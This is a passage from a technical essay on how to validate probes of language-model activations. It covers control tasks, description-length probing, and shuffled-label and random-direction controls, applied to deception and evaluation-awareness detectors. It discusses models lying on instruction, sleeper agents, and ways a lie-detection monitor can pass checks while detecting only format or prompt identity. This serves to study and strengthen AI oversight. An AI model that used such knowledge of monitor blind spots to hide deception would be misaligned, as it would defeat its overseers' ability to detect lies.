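| Linear, restricted weights | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network has about 1.07 million weights, and the ordinary linear probe has about 46,000. The larger network's accuracy is 0.1 percentage points higher on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the same kind of probe does nearly as well on tags that have nothing to do with grammar. The linear probe has a larger gap between its accuracy on real and random tags, but it still learned the random tags for 71% of words.

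Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and that knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech. If so, the probe's higher accuracy on the first layer doesn't mean that layer represents grammar better.

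### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task isn't a fair comparison. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, so a probe needs information about the sentence to tag it, whereas the control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, which makes the task easier in one respect but also unnatural. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since people learn much of their language, including word meanings, that way.

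Their deeper objection is to the question that motivated the control, whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe has just learned the task. They define the information that an activation $R$ carries about a tag $T$ as

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Any probe gives an estimate of the remaining uncertainty, and on average that estimate can only be too high. A more accurate probe brings it closer to the truth. On this view, a probe that learns the task has thereby shown that the information was there, and restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse.

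A model computes its activations from the text, so the activations cannot contain more information about the tags than the text does. If no two inputs produce identical activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the text. A perfect probe would therefore give every such model the same score, which would measure a property of English instead of the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward consequence of the argument and conclude that researchers should ask how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

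Their main objection seems right for a deployed monitor. If a larger probe catches more lies on new responses at the same false-positive rate, its capacity to memorise is no reason to reject it. The objection is weaker against the claim that a model represents deception, because that claim is about how readily available the information is.

Pimentel and colleagues recommend replacing random tags with a comparison between the full activation and a reduced version that keeps only some known information, such as the word's identity. They tested this on BERT, a language model from 2018, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate than simple word vectors in only five languages, and by at most 9%. The naive Bayes classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on harmful prompts is a similar comparison, because it shows how well a classifier can do using only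 words and short phrases.

### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of how easily a probe can extract information. Suppose a sender has a set of activations and their labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a small block of labels without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until the receiver has every label.

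If there are $K$ possible labels and the blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total number of bits is

$$t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\!\left(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples gives to the next block of labels. A probe that finds a general rule early makes good predictions from then on, so the total is small. A probe that has to learn each word separately keeps making expensive mistakes. Accuracy at the end of training doesn't show this difference.

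Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a neural-network probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors only) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. The likely reason is the ambiguity Pimentel and colleagues pointed out. Layer 0 has no information about the rest of the sentence, so a probe must sometimes mistag "love" on the real task but never has to on the random one. The random tags still took far more bits to send.

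The choice of probe affected accuracy much more than it affected description length, which is measured in bits. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes of neural network probe at layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the real tags took fewer bits for all ten. This makes description length a better basis for claims about representation, although it still requires a control task that makes sense for the data.

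### A control score that depends on the model

A control task is supposed to measure what the probe can learn by itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case in which a control task led to the opposite conclusion from another standard check.

Instead of training a separate classifier, they trained a sequence of 200 artificial tokens to put in front of the sentence, so that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would output the right tag. GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, and repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which knows nothing about language:

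| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Neural-network probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the untrained model, prompting did little better than always guessing the most common tag, which gets 12.58% of the real tags right. This suggests the method learns almost nothing by itself. But prompting also had the highest accuracy on the random tags, 74.48%, and so the lowest selectivity of the three methods.

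Li and colleagues blame the control task. They argue that if it measured only the probe, its score would not change with the model, yet all three scores fell when they removed GPT-2's training. They are right that the control score also depends on the model, because a probe can learn random tags for words only if the activations make the words easy to tell apart.

However, these results don't rule out the possibility that the prompting method learns the task itself. The artificial tokens work by steering GPT-2's computation, and a network with random weights probably gives them very little to steer. On the trained model, which is the one researchers want to study, the tokens did learn an arbitrary tag for most words. The low scores on the untrained model show that the tokens need GPT-2's trained weights to do this, but not how much of the 94.28% reflects information already in GPT-2.

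A control score therefore describes a probe together with the activations it reads, so a researcher who changes the model or the layer would have to rerun the control.

### One label per response

Hewitt and Liang's method relies on repeated words. "The" occurs thousands of times, so a probe that memorises the word's random tag during training can use it again in the test. Deception datasets usually have one label per response, and responses rarely repeat.

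The simplest adaptation is to shuffle the labels among the responses and retrain the probe, which is called a shuffled-label control. It can't measure how much a probe can memorise, although it resembles a control task.

A linear probe can nearly always memorise a small dataset. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate three points however they are labelled, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. With four points, some labellings can't be separated. For example, if two opposite corners of a square have one label and the other two corners have the other, no straight line separates the two pairs.

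The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Fitting $n$ responses exactly means finding weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w^\top x_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n$$

With $d$ entries per activation, there are $d+1$ unknowns. If $n$ is at most $d+1$ and the points are in general position, meaning that they don't happen to line up in some lower-dimensional way, these equations have a solution for every possible choice of labels. Cover's theorem extends this to larger datasets. It gives the number of ways of labelling the points that a linear classifier can fit:

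$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

A linear classifier can fit 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points in two dimensions. In the two exceptions, opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different ones. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier can fit every labelling up to $n=d+1$ and exactly half of them at $n=2(d+1)$.

A linear probe on activations with 8,192 entries can fit any labels on as many as 8,193 responses, so it can fit random labels on a dataset of 400. Developers often penalise large weights, which may prevent a perfect fit, but a probe with so many more weights than examples can still memorise many of the labels.

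Memorising shuffled labels does not help a probe classify new responses. The shuffled labels have no connection to the activations, so on average the probe gets 50% of new responses right if the two labels are equally common. This is true of both a linear probe and a neural network with a million weights. If both score 95% with the real labels, both have a "selectivity" of 45 points, even if one can memorise far more than the other.

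Hewitt and Liang distinguished their control from earlier work that gave random labels to individual examples to test whether neural networks could fit pure noise, measured on the training data. They instead gave each word the same random tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the tags and apply them to new sentences.

### What shuffling can catch

A shuffled-label control is still useful for checking the experiment. If a probe trained on shuffled labels does better than chance on new responses, something is wrong with the experiment.

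The researcher may have scored the probe on some of its own training data, or may have chosen the best of many probes by looking at the test results. With 100 test responses, the accuracy of a probe that performs at chance has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 80 such probes, one for each layer of a large model, would score about 62% if the layers were independent, and somewhat less in practice because neighbouring layers are similar. The researcher can detect this selection effect with shuffled labels only by repeating the choice of layer as well as the training.

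The control can miss other kinds of leakage. Suppose a dataset contains ten near-copies of each response, spread between the training and test data. A probe can then get the real labels right by matching test responses to their copies in the training data. If the researcher shuffles the labels one response at a time, the copies receive conflicting labels and the control score falls to chance, even though the leak remains. To detect the leak, the researcher has to shuffle the labels between groups of copies, so that all the copies of a response share one label.

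If the prompt gives away the answer, shuffling the labels after computing the activations breaks the link between prompt and label, which hides the problem. In general, a random-label control can detect only errors that still affect the results after the labels are shuffled.

The score also depends on whether the researcher shuffles the test labels as well as the training labels. If they shuffle both, a fair experiment gives results close to 50%, with some spread because the test set is finite. If they shuffle only the training labels, the average is still 50%, but individual runs can be far above or below it, so a single shuffle is not enough. The probe then behaves much like a random direction, and some random directions separated the sleeper agent's prompts very well.

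### A control at chance

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) used a shuffled-label control on probes that predict whether a question can be answered from a set of documents. They made three versions of each of 2,391 questions. In one version the documents contained the answer, in another they did not, and in the third they contained two conflicting answers. A linear probe classified each version into one of these three categories using the activation at the last token of the prompt.

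Across the 13 models used for the control, the probe's accuracy with the real labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, its accuracy averaged 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Random guessing on the 1,435 test examples would give almost the same result, an average of 0.333 with a standard deviation of 0.012.

Huq and colleagues go a little too far in taking this as a sign that the probe depends on meaningful labels and isn't simply separating arbitrary classes. A probe could separate arbitrary classes perfectly in training and still score 0.33 on new questions. The result is evidence against errors such as testing on the training data, though keeping all three versions of a question on the same side of the split probably did more to prevent leakage.

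The control also can't rule out a shortcut in the data. Each example with conflicting evidence contains two versions of one document that differ mainly in the answer, so a probe might detect only that a document appears twice, not that the versions disagree. With shuffled labels, the probe would score 0.33 in either case.

### Random labels for positions

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used a closer equivalent to the word-based control task in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had a model reason through a question in writing and saved the activation at each token. They then inserted each saved activation into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the activation as a success. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation.

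Earlier tokens in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance just by estimating a token's position. The same positions recur in every piece of reasoning, as words recur in sentences, and Mehrafarin and Konstas used this to build two controls. Both controls used different questions for training and testing.

In the origin control, they gave every activation at a given position the same random label. For example, all the activations at the 30th token might count as successes and all those at the 31st as failures. A probe can do well only by detecting the position. In the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but a probe can no longer learn which questions succeed there.

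These are the mean AUROCs over 25 reasoning tasks:

| Model | Real labels | Random label for each position | Real labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Both controls score above 0.5, so the activations contain information about position that a linear probe can use. A plain shuffle over all the activations would have given about 0.5 and would not have revealed this.

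The within-position control is the better test of the suspected shortcut because it preserves the connection between position and success. Under this control, the probe scores only about 0.55 from position alone. The origin control tests more broadly whether the probe can learn an arbitrary label for each position. A high score on it would be a warning, but it wouldn't mean that position helps with the real labels.

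The averages don't show that one probe failed. On questions about causal judgement, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of only 0.524 with the real labels, slightly worse than the origin control. The Llama probe for the same task reached 0.800, which was 0.243 above its origin control.

### Six rejected results

A control can also show that a metric is too easy. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained neural-network probes on a model's activations to find the answers to simple tasks, such as naming an object's colour or a country's capital. A probe was correct if the right answer was among its top ten guesses. For the control, Nadaf shuffled the answers among the inputs and trained an identical probe. A result counted as a success only if the real probe scored at least 0.05 higher than the control.

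On the colour task, the probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 across six models. The controls scored between 0.88 and 0.99, so Nadaf rejected all six results.

The control scores were high because a few colours account for most of the answers. A probe that ignores the object and always lists the ten most common colours is right about 88% of the time. The task has only 85 objects, with about 17 in the test set, so a control score can easily rise above 88% if the shuffle happens to put few rare colours in the test set. Memorised inputs were not the cause, since the probes had not seen the test objects in training.

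By contrast, when the task was to name a word's first letter, the best probe scored 0.912 and its control scored 0.346. The control helped separate real findings from empty ones, although comparing each probe with a list of the ten most common answers would also have revealed the colour problem.

A deception probe scored by AUROC or balanced accuracy wouldn't have this particular problem, but one scored by ordinary accuracy could.

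### A control task for a deception probe

To adapt the original method to deception, a researcher needs something that recurs in both the training and test data, as words do in sentences. System prompts are a natural choice. Suppose that a developer wanted to train a probe on Varied Deception, the trivia set from Cooney and colleagues, which has about 40 responses for each of its 128 honest and lying prompts. A control task could work like this:

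1. Give each of the 128 prompts a random label, 0 or 1. Half of the honest prompts and half of the lying prompts should get each label, so that the random labels have no connection to lying.
2. Split the data by trivia question, so that every prompt appears in both the training and test data but no question does.
3. Train the probe on the random labels, using the same layer, token pooling and settings as for the real probe.
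4. Measure its AUROC on the test responses, and repeat the process with perhaps 20 different random assignments.
5. Subtract the average from the AUROC of the real probe on the same split.

The control score would probably be high. If each prompt shifts the activations in its own direction, the probe only has to separate 128 average activations, and with thousands of weights it can fit any labels assigned to them.

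Suppose the real probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the control averages 0.93. This would show that the activations identify the prompt and that the probe can learn a separate label for each one. Recognising 128 familiar prompts could then account for nearly all of the 0.96. This result wouldn't prove that the real probe works this way, since a single direction for deception, if the model has one, might be easier to learn than 128 separate labels. Voita and Titov's method could help by showing whether the real labels take far fewer bits to encode than the random ones.

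A more direct check is to test the real probe on prompts that were not in its training data, where labels memorised for particular prompts don't help. If the AUROC stays at 0.96, memorisation does not explain the score, however high the control score is. If it falls to 0.70, the probe relied heavily on its particular training prompts.

A control score near 0.5 would mean that the probe did not reach 0.96 by recognizing individual prompts. The probe could still be detecting something that the lying prompts have in common, such as pressure on the model.

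The recurring feature must be one that could predict the real label. The facts that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used for training would not work. Each fact appears under both the honest and the deceptive instruction, so recognising it can't help with the real task, even though a probe might easily learn a random label for it. Randomising the labels of the two instructions would also not work, because giving them different labels either reproduces the real task or reverses it.

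Topics are a better choice when a dataset has more lies about some subjects than others. The researcher could give each topic a random label, or follow Mehrafarin and Konstas and shuffle the real labels within each topic. If 80% of responses about money and 20% of those about geography are lies, shuffling within topics keeps those shares, so the control measures how well a probe can do by recognising the topic alone.

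The same within-group shuffle would be useless on the 128 prompts if every response to a lying prompt were a lie. All the labels within a group would be identical, so shuffling them would change nothing and the selectivity would be zero whatever the probe had learned. The shuffle only works with prompts under which the model sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth.

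## Can a low false-positive rate stand in for a random-label control?

A developer who has tested a deception probe at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) on ordinary chat can make a good case for skipping the random-label control. Hewitt and Liang designed that control to find out what a network represents, but the developer wants to know how well the probe detects lies. A probe that catches 70% of lies and flags 1% of harmless chat works for this purpose, regardless of how well another probe could learn random labels.

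Memorising its training data also can't help a probe on text unlike that data. When Cooney and colleagues tested their probes on trivia questions, for example, none of the training prompts appeared in the test. Huq and colleagues found that probes trained on shuffled labels fall to chance on new examples, so a random-label control would probably have added little.

The chat data seem to serve as a control. The probe wasn't trained on them, so it can't have fitted them, and they contain little or no deception. A score unrelated to deception would presumably flag 1% of deceptive responses, the same rate as on chat. On this view, 1% is the chance level, and a true-positive rate (TPR) of 70% is 69 points above it.

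Most of this argument holds up, but the chance level need not be 1%.

### Any score can have a 1% false-positive rate

Any score has an FPR of about 1% on chat if the threshold is set at the 99th percentile of its chat scores. This is true of a trained probe, a probe trained on shuffled labels, random weights and even the response's word count. The number of deceptive responses that a useless score flags at that threshold depends on how those responses differ from chat.

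Suppose 1% of chat responses are longer than 600 words, and the deceptive test set consists of reports, 80% of which are longer than 600 words. A rule that flags everything over 600 words would have an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 80% without using any information about deception. The rule would flag honest reports of similar length just as often.

Deceptive test sets often differ from chat in features such as long system prompts, roleplay, invented documents or a fixed reply format, and any of these can change the activations.

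### A toy case

In this invented case, deception makes no difference to the activations. They vary in only 10 independent directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Chat and the test transcripts have the same spread, but their averages are 6 standard deviations apart because the test transcripts, both honest and deceptive, have a different format from chat.

A linear probe measures position along one direction. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shift from chat to the test set. It is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The probe then sees a shift of $6c$. Its 1% threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the chat average, so the share of deceptive transcripts that it flags is

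$$\text{TPR} = \Phi(6c - 2.33)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In 10 dimensions, a random direction is as likely to have a negative cosine as a positive one, and the median size of the cosine is 0.23.

| Random direction | Cosine | Chat flagged | Deceptive transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical unfavourable | −0.23 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Perpendicular to the shift | 0 | 1% | 1% |
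| Typical favourable | 0.23 | 1% | 17% |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.84 | 1% | 99.6% |

Random directions cannot distinguish lies from honest answers, but on average they flag about 15% of the deceptive transcripts, and about one in eight flags more than half.

The average TPR of random directions is above 1% because an unfavourable direction can fall at most one percentage point below 1%, while a favourable one can rise up to 99 points above it. AUROC doesn't have this asymmetry, so random directions can have a mean AUROC of 0.5 and still flag far more than 1% of the test set on average. For separating chat from the test set, the typical favourable direction has an AUROC of 0.83 and its reverse has 0.17, which average 0.5. Their TPRs are 17% and 0.01%, which average 8.5%.

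The share flagged depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With the same shift in 1,000 dimensions, a typical favourable direction flags only 1.4%, and the best of 1,000 directions flags about 4%.

### How large is the effect in real models?

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies probes for whether a model can tell a test from real use. The standard data for scoring these probes have synthetic multiple-choice questions as one class and requests from real users as the other, so the classes differ greatly in format. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993.

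Noël also worked out how well an arbitrary direction should do. The expected squared separation along a random direction, in standard deviations, is roughly

$$\frac{|\delta|^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages and the total variance adds up the variance in every direction. In the toy case, this ratio is 36/10, or 3.6. Noël's measurements predicted a mean AUROC of 0.570 for random directions at a single layer, ignoring their sign, which implies a ratio of only about 0.06. The observed mean was 0.599. With normal scores of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.599 gives a TPR of about 2.4% at a 1% FPR, so the toy case exaggerates the effect for these data.

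The effect may be even smaller elsewhere. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, random directions had AUROCs close to 0.5 at separating WildChat conversations from prompts in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie.

But the TPR can also be much larger. On the hazardous questions that Al Zami and colleagues studied, one random direction in 40 had an AUROC of at least 0.926, which would give a TPR of 39% under the same normal assumption. Random directions can therefore separate some real datasets very well, but this AUROC is for separating lies from honest answers to similar questions, not from chat, so it doesn't show how a threshold set on chat would perform.

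### Running control probes at the chat threshold

A developer can measure the chance level by giving the control probes the same test as the real one:

1. Set the real probe's threshold on chat and measure its TPR on the deceptive test set.
2. Make many control probes, for example 1,000 random directions and several hundred probes retrained on shuffled labels. Use the same layer and token pooling as for the real probe.
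3. Give each control probe its own threshold, at the 99th percentile of its scores on the same chat responses.
4. Measure each control probe's TPR on the same deceptive test set.

With $N$ control probes of one kind, the result to report is

$$\text{TPR}_{\text{real}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{TPR}_i$$

along with the share of control probes that did at least as well as the real one.

The share matters because control TPRs can vary widely. If a trained probe in the toy case has a TPR of 60%, about one random direction in eleven would do as well, even though the probe beats the average random direction by 45 points.

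The controls must also have the same freedom to change sign as the real probe. If training fixes the real probe's sign, the random directions should keep the signs they were drawn with. If the developer reversed the real probe after looking at the test results, the developer should be able to reverse each control probe in the same way.

This check is an inference from the results above, and no published study appears to have run it. Al Zami and colleagues came closest. They set a 1% threshold on Alpaca for their probes but not for the random directions, which they compared with the probes only by AUROC. They already had the activations, so setting that threshold would have taken little extra work.

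A probe must beat the controls to give evidence that its training helped, but one that does may still be detecting the format. In the toy case, a probe pointing exactly along the shift flags 99.99% of the deceptive transcripts, more than almost any random direction, and would flag just as many honest ones. Training could easily produce such a probe if the deceptive training prompts and the test both used roleplay.

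A detector can be useful even when control probes also score well. According to Anthropic, defection is highly prominent in the activations of its sleeper agents. When a property is that prominent, some random directions can detect it too, and subtracting their scores from the detector's would understate how well the detector works.

### Honest answers in the test format

A more direct way to check for a difference in format is to run the real probe on honest responses from the same source as the lies. Al Zami and colleagues did this for Llama 3.3 70B on five datasets. These are averages over the datasets:

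| Probe | Lies flagged, Alpaca threshold | Honest answers flagged, Alpaca threshold | Lies flagged when 1% of honest answers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 28% | 3% | 32% |
| Honest and deceptive roles | 41% | 3% | 47% |
| Known and unknowable answers | 34% | 23% | 21% |
| Roles and answers combined | 47% | 7% | 38% |

At thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless text, the probes flagged 3% to 23% of honest answers. The probe built from known and unknowable answers has a detection rate 33 percentage points above the 1% chance level, but only 11 points above the rate at which it flags honest answers.

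The Alpaca threshold also ranks the probes in the wrong order. At that threshold, the combined probe catches the most lies, 47% against 41% for the role probe. At equal false-positive rates on honest answers, the role probe catches 47% and the combined probe 38%. A developer who compared probes only at a 1% false-positive rate on chat would have picked the combined probe, which raises more false alarms in these settings.

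The threshold can also be too high to detect lies. On the hazardous questions, the instruction-trained probe ranked lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.936, but none of the 139 lies scored above its Alpaca threshold.

A probe can rely on a simple shortcut and still have a low false-positive rate, even when that rate is averaged over honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues built another probe from roles that deny knowing things, such as an amnesiac witness. On the hazardous questions, it flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, but it also flagged 95% of the answers in which the model honestly said it didn't know. Only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were of that kind, so the probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.91.

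A detector can also use the presence of an instruction as a shortcut. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated truthful responses almost perfectly from lies told on instruction, but barely separated them from spontaneous lies. The gap remained when each lie was paired with a truthful response to the same example, so harder scenarios for the spontaneous lies don't fully explain it.

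If a developer can measure both the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate on text like that seen in deployment, the random-label control adds little to a claim about detection, and a low false-positive rate can replace it. A false-positive rate from chat cannot replace the control if the true-positive rate comes from staged scenarios, because the difference between the two rates may come from the staging.

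### Controls for probes built from prompts

Shuffling labels needs some care when the training examples come in pairs. Noël re-examined a published evaluation-awareness probe whose weights were an average difference over 204 pairs of texts. To build a control, Noël swapped the labels at random within each pair, giving

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for pair $i$, and $s_i$ is randomly 1 or −1. This is a reasonable control for that probe because the pairs differ from one another. The difference within a single pair had a cosine of only 0.138 with the average difference.

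The same method would fail if every pair pointed the same way, because random swaps would then produce only the real direction or its reverse. Noël's training data put identical text under two framings, and the direction from a single pair had a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction. A typical swapped version would have a cosine of about 0.98 with either the real direction or its reverse, so about half of the controls would be nearly identical to the real probe.

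Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on similar pairs. The problem may be smaller for their probe because it isn't a simple difference of averages, but a developer should still compare the control directions with the real one before relying on the controls.

Random prompts are a better control for such probes than random labels. Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 roles at random from a published list of 274, collected activations in the same way as for their honest and deceptive roles, and divided them into groups of the same sizes. On a held-out set of lies, the 97.5th percentile for these random groupings was an AUROC of 0.955. The real role probe scored 0.977, so it passed, but by much less than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest. On the hazardous questions it failed, scoring 0.912, below the random groupings' 97.5th percentile of 0.938.

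Natarajan and colleagues also wrote seven pairs of control prompts about things other than deception, such as jokes and roleplay. The resulting probes' scores resembled one another more than those of the deception probes. They took this as support for the deception probes, but did not report how many deceptive responses the control probes would flag at a 1% FPR. They subtracted the median Alpaca score from each probe's scores, which puts half of the Alpaca responses below zero but doesn't determine the share above any other threshold.

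### Choosing among many probes

In the toy case, trying 1,000 random directions and keeping the best raises the TPR from 17% to over 99%. Developers make a similar selection when they choose among many trained probes that differ in layer, prompt or token pooling. The FPR on chat can't reveal the effects of this selection, because every candidate gets a threshold that flags 1% of the chat data.

Testing a probe on new deceptive transcripts can reveal whether it scored best because of chance errors in a small test set, since that advantage will disappear on new data. But the test won't expose a probe that scored best by responding to the format, as the best direction in the toy case does, because it will do equally well on new transcripts in that format.

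Natarajan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a probe. The standard prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. Using each dataset's own labels to pick its probe raised this to 0.797, but choosing a single probe on 150 validation examples raised it only to 0.721. Those examples came from three of the ten datasets and weren't used in the final test. Most of the larger improvement therefore came from picking a separate probe for each dataset, which a developer couldn't do without labelled examples of the deception in question.

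The gap between 0.721 and 0.797 may exist because different kinds of deception need different probes, or because the best probe on each dataset scored highest partly by chance. One dataset has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors of that size, the best would appear about 0.13 better than it was. Many of the 16 deception-specific probes gave similar scores, so the actual inflation is probably smaller.

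Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the best probe came first by luck. They split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so its first place wasn't only luck. But ranks don't show how much of its higher AUROC would remain on the other half. They also created new test scenarios for each of 16 types of deception. The probe designed for each type beat the standard probe on 12 of them. This is good evidence that matching the probe to the threat helps, although language models generated both the prompts and the scenarios.

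Choosing a layer can also inflate results. Evaluation-awareness studies often report a probe's AUROC at its best layer, reversing its sign if the AUROC is below 0.5. When Noël chose the layer and sign for the swapped-label directions in the same way, their AUROCs were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published probe's, across eight combinations of model and prompt format. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published AUROC was 0.69, and the swapped-label controls averaged 0.72 with one prompt format and 0.70 with the other.

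Such a correction barely changed another study's finding that evaluation-awareness scores rise with model size. The correlation across 15 models was 0.60, and it was still 0.56 after Noël subtracted the part of the scores due to choosing the best layer. But Noël couldn't run the full direction control on those models, and the choice of prompt may matter more. Across 36 prompt pairs on four Qwen models, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94.

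To correct for selection, the developer has to repeat the whole search with control probes. If the real search tried every combination of 20 layers and 20 prompts and kept the probe with the highest TPR, each control run should also build 400 probes and keep the best. Comparing the best real probe with single random probes would favor the real probe, because only it was selected from 400.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses a similar idea to select several findings instead of one. It searches for properties of examples that predict a model's errors, then shuffles each property's yes-or-no values to create decoys. It uses the decoys to estimate the share of discoveries that are false, and sets the threshold for a discovery to keep that estimate at or below 10%.

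Suppose 40 of 400 candidate probes catch more than half of the lies at the chat threshold, and 2% of control probes do too. At the control rate, we would expect about 8 of the 400 candidates to pass by chance, so around a fifth of the 40 may be false discoveries.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same approach to classifiers for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, permuting the labels and refitting the probe. A probe meant to distinguish two kinds of dementia had an AUROC of 0.670. The shuffled-label probes averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106. The p-value was 0.099, so the result could plausibly be luck, though it would have looked more convincing if compared only with the shuffled-label average.

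### Which check reveals which fault?

| Fault | Does a 1% FPR on chat reveal it? | Does a shuffled-label control reveal it? | Better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage between training and test data | No | Sometimes | Keep related examples on the same side of the split, and shuffle labels by group |
| Selection among many probes | No | Only if it repeats the whole search | New test data, plus a full search with control probes |
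| Difference in domain between chat and the test set | No | Partly, if the control probes use the chat threshold | Honest responses in the test format |
| Over-triggering on harmless text | Only on new text that resembles the chat | No | Hard negatives and samples of real traffic |
| Memorisation of training examples | No | Not if each example has its own random label | New prompts and topics; a control task with recurring labels to measure capacity |

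The chat test is designed to find only one fault in the table, over-triggering, and it can miss many cases of that. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The model had been instructed to protect the company and was asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. A false-positive rate measured on chats with few stories or spokesperson roles would barely reflect these errors.

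Several controls together can still miss a fault. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a study of probes for trained dishonesty, used shuffled labels, comparisons of equal-length responses, added noise, and train-test splits that kept each question on one side. These controls address leakage and some differences in style, but none of them measures false positives on unrelated text.

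A probe can pass every check in the table and still have a fault. One such fault is aliasing, in which two possible labels agree on all the training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) is about this problem.

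## What do both controls miss?

When two labels are aliased, the training data can't show which one a probe has learned. Dylan Jayabahu designed the game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* to alias two labels.

### Allies and rivals

The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and which letter means 0 and which means 1 changes from trial to trial.

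| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. Training a probe to read the truth on these trials therefore uses the same labels as training it to read the prescribed answer, and produces an identical probe. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites.

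This determines how the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials are related. Switching from the true bit to the prescribed answer turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, but leaves the scores alone. Every correctly ordered pair becomes a wrongly ordered one, and the reverse, while ties count as half either way. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

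The sum holds for any model and any layer, so measuring it only checks the code.

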